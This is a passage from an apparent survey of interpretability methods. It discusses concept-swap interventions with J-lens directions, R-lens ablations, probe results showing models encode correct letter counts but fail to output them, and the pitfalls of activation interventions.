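Even a specific effect may be trivial if the researcher only checks whether the model outputs the word whose direction they added. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) compared steering towards an answer label with adding a constant to that label's final score, and the two gave identical accuracy on the downstream tasks. In a better test, the researcher changes one concept and checks whether the model outputs a different word that depends on it.

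### Swapping two concepts

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues ran this kind of test by exchanging two concepts inside a vector. Let v_s be the J-lens direction for the concept to take out, such as France, and v_t the direction for the one to put in, such as China. These form the two columns of a matrix V, and the swap is

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + αV(σ(c) − c)

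V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the amounts of the two directions that come closest to rebuilding h. The vector c holds these two amounts, σ swaps them, and α is the strength of the swap, normally 1.

The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two directions usually overlap. Suppose France is (1, 0, 0), China is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the vector is (2.3, 0.4, 2). The vector is then 2 units of France plus 0.5 of China, with a remainder of (0, 0, 2). Measuring it along the China direction alone would give 1.7 instead of 0.5, because the France component partly points that way too. The swap leaves 0.5 units of France, 2 of China and the same remainder, so the vector becomes (1.7, 1.6, 2).

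Gurnee and colleagues applied the France-to-China swap at every token position across a band of intermediate layers. They used the same swap on prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's instead. Raising the score of a single output word couldn't have produced three different answers.

A follow-up test used 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The right answer for the new concept ranked first in 76 trials (40%), or in 101 (53%) when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept's direction had been weak before the swap. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or its representation of them may not line up with the directions for the number tokens. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence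 that the model doesn't use a concept.

Swaps also worked on concepts that the prompt never named. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this one, swaps succeeded 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

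The direction for "ant" might already contain some of "6". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by making swaps at different depths. If "ant" worked only by bringing in "6", swapping the animals and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the logit lens and tuned lens as mainly tools for decoding, with little use in interventions. But in a direct comparison on two-step questions, removing these lenses' directions did change the output, though only about half as much as removing J-lens directions.

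### One word, used in some tasks and not in others

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages whose language was obvious but never named, then swapped the direction for that language with another language's across the tokens of the question. After a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer about the pre-euro currency from "Peseta" to "Franc" and its word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour".

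But when asked to continue the passage, the model kept writing in Spanish, and it still noticed an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, and the pattern held across eight passages. The model therefore used the readable word to answer questions about the language, but apparently not to write in it.

This is partly because the swap changed only the question's tokens. The vectors within the passage still contained Spanish, and the model could use them when it continued the text. Even so, whether a model uses a readable concept depends on the task. The concept "money" at the word "pound" might matter when the model later answers a question about what the woman paid, but not when it predicts "for" as the next word.

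### How much a word list leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of a concept's representation the J-lens can read. They recorded the model's vector just before it responded to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into its best approximation from 16 J-lens directions and the remainder.

The lens-readable part held a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance. Variance goes with the square of length, so this part was about a quarter as long as the whole vector. To compare the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They swapped its choice for another item that hadn't been among its ten likeliest answers:

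| What they swapped | New item reached the top five |
|---|---|
| The items' own J-lens directions | 88% of trials |
| The lens-readable part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

When they also held the relevant J-lens directions at their original values, the 5% fell to zero. The rest of the vector had evidently worked by making later layers write the concept back into the readable part.

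The researchers made all the changes the same size, which enlarged the readable part nearly fourfold relative to the rest. The percentages therefore compare the two parts at equal size, not at their natural sizes in the model. But in another test, where the model reported concepts that the researchers had injected, the rest of the vector did poorly even at several times the strength, so size can't explain the whole difference between the two parts.

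The J-lens finds directions by their effect on output words, so it is less surprising that the readable part controls what the model names. Two-step questions are a harder test because the hidden concept is not the answer. In these questions, the readable part of each hidden concept held 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 cases, while swapping the rest of the concept did so in 28%. Holding the readable directions fixed during the second kind of swap reduced its success rate from 28% to 6%.

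A word list leaves out more than 90% of a concept vector's variance. Variance measures only size, so the omitted part may contain little that matters to a given question. The small readable part seems to matter most for naming a concept or reasoning from it.

Other tasks depend much more on what the list omits. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. In the heaviest version of this intervention, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. The model still judged sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and extracted answers from a passage almost as well as before.

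There is also direct evidence that the model uses information the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the readouts, and a swap that turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. A readout at "pound" might similarly omit the word's part of speech or place in the sentence, even if the model relies on both.

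These results come from Claude models, and some related findings may not carry over to other designs. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated many of the tests on models that pass a vector through the same layers several times. Asking these models to bring a concept to mind did not change the concept's rank in the J-lens.

### Removing R-lens directions

The strongest claim that early layers are readable comes from work on the relevance lens (R-lens), which changes the J-lens's backward pass to reduce accumulated error. Its developers tested whether the model uses the directions the lens finds. They took 30 two-step questions and removed the direction for the hidden concept, such as "Mars" in a question about the colour of the fourth planet. They sampled eight answers to each question before and after the removal, had a small language model grade them, and measured how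 much accuracy fell. They repeated the test with J-lens and logit-lens directions.

Removing the R-lens directions from all layers caused a larger loss in every model than removing the other directions. Removing directions from only the first half of the layers gave the same result in most models, but not in the two smaller mixture-of-experts models. The effect was especially strong in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the largest model tested.

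The first-half test is more relevant to early layers, and it gives some evidence that models use what the R-lens reads there. But the first half extends well past the early layers, so the damage could come from changes at layer 20 rather than layer 2. The developers also compared the R-lens only with other lenses. If a vector has a larger component along the R-lens direction than along the other lenses' directions, removing that component takes away more of the vector, which could do more damage whatever the direction represents. Removing the same amount along random directions would control for this.

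The developers removed each direction at the second-to-last token of the prompt. In "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", that token belongs to "originated". This would leave "Japan" intact at "sushi", where it appeared in the R-lens reading at layer 2, and later positions could still attend to it there. The ablations therefore show that the hidden concept matters near the end of the question, but they don't test the early reading at the word itself. Testing that would require removing "Japan" at "sushi" in only the first few layers.

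### A correct count that doesn't reach the answer

A model can also give a wrong answer even when a probe can decode the right one. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on counting letters, using prompts such as "The number of 'p's in 'apple' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be right 33% of the time, and most models did little better. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always gave the same number, usually 1, while the Llama base models spread their answers almost evenly.

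Linear probes did far better. At the last token of the word, they recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers, on words they hadn't seen in training. They could do so whether or not the model then answered correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to give its answer, so some of the information seems to be lost between the two positions.

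Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the correct answer and then suppress it. The probes don't quite establish that the models compute it. The number of times a letter appears in a word is a simple sum, so if the vector contains the word's spelling, a linear probe could do the adding itself. One could check this by asking the model about the letter "a" and testing whether a probe can recover the number of "p"s just as well. If it can, the vector probably contains the spelling, and the model may never have worked out the count.

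To study the suppression, the researchers used the logit lens on about 100 questions that each model had answered wrongly. At each layer, they subtracted the probability of the right answer from that of the wrong answer the model eventually gave. The gap grew mainly in the last one or two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward block of the second-to-last layer added about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention about 9 and its feed-forward block about 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, almost all the increase (7.5 points) came from the last feed-forward block.

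But the gap had to become positive at some layer, because the researchers chose questions that the model got wrong. If earlier readouts spread their probability over thousands of tokens, both answers would start near zero, and the gap would appear only once the model settled on a number. The model could then favour "1" in the late layers without ever having favoured the correct "2".

Activation patching gives more independent support. The output of one attention head in Qwen's last layer was copied from a prompt where the model preferred the right answer into a run with a different word or letter. This made the right answer less likely, which suggests that the head does suppress it. A stronger test would be to remove the suspected components and check whether the model then counts correctly.

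Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, found a similar gap in two models that answer questions about images. Using a probe built on the logit lens, they estimated that the visual evidence for the right answer was present but unused in 84.4% of one model's errors and 70.0% of the other's. After allowing for mistakes by the probe, the lower bounds were 77.5% and 61.0%. They then increased the models' attention to the relevant object. This corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found the evidence as where it hadn't. Unlike decoding alone, this result suggests the models could have used at least some of the evidence the probe found.

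### Limits of interventions

Interventions can create vectors that the model would never produce. In the toy example, a swap at double strength leaves −1 units of France and 3.5 of China. A vector with a negative amount of France may not correspond to any real sentence, and the model's response to it may be weak evidence of how the model normally works. Damaged output is one warning sign. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, removing the false answer's direction made the response worse in 3 of the 25 cases.

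Researchers often have to judge how strong to make a change. In Gurnee and colleagues' concept swaps, doubling the strength raised the success rate from 40% to 53%, and it isn't obvious which figure better describes the model. The normal strength may be too weak if the lens has found the concept's direction only roughly, while double strength may force an answer. Reporting results over a range of strengths, with random directions as a control at each one, would be more informative than reporting only the strength that works best.

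The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer where it is made. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) added J-lens directions for 300 words to 19 open models, about halfway through each. In 18 of them, the chosen word then ranked first among 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words. In Qwen3-8B it ranked first for only 52%, but adding the directions 73% of the way through the model raised this to 98.7%, so a test at the halfway layer alone would have badly underestimated the effect.

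In the same experiment, adding one word's direction also changed the scores of the other words, and these changes correlated with how much the words' directions overlapped (an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with at most 0.04 after shuffling the words). Adding "dollar" would therefore probably also raise the scores of "yen" and "cents". A control such as "giraffe" can't show whether an effect is specific to the dollar or to money in general. Testing whether the model represents a particular currency requires other currencies as controls.

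Later layers may also compensate for a change. In *Steering the Language Axis*, removing the language direction from early or middle layers left the output 89% Chinese, the same as with no intervention. Removing it from the last layer cut this to about 18%. Later layers may have restored the direction from other information, or they may never have used the earlier version. Holding a direction fixed at every layer prevents it from returning, but disturbs the model more and makes it harder to tell which layer mattered.

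An intervention that has no effect is especially hard to interpret when it tests an early reading of a single word. If removing "money" from the vector at "pound" after layer 2 doesn't change the output, the model may not have been using that information. But the vector still identifies the word as "pound", so layer 6 could add the association with money again.
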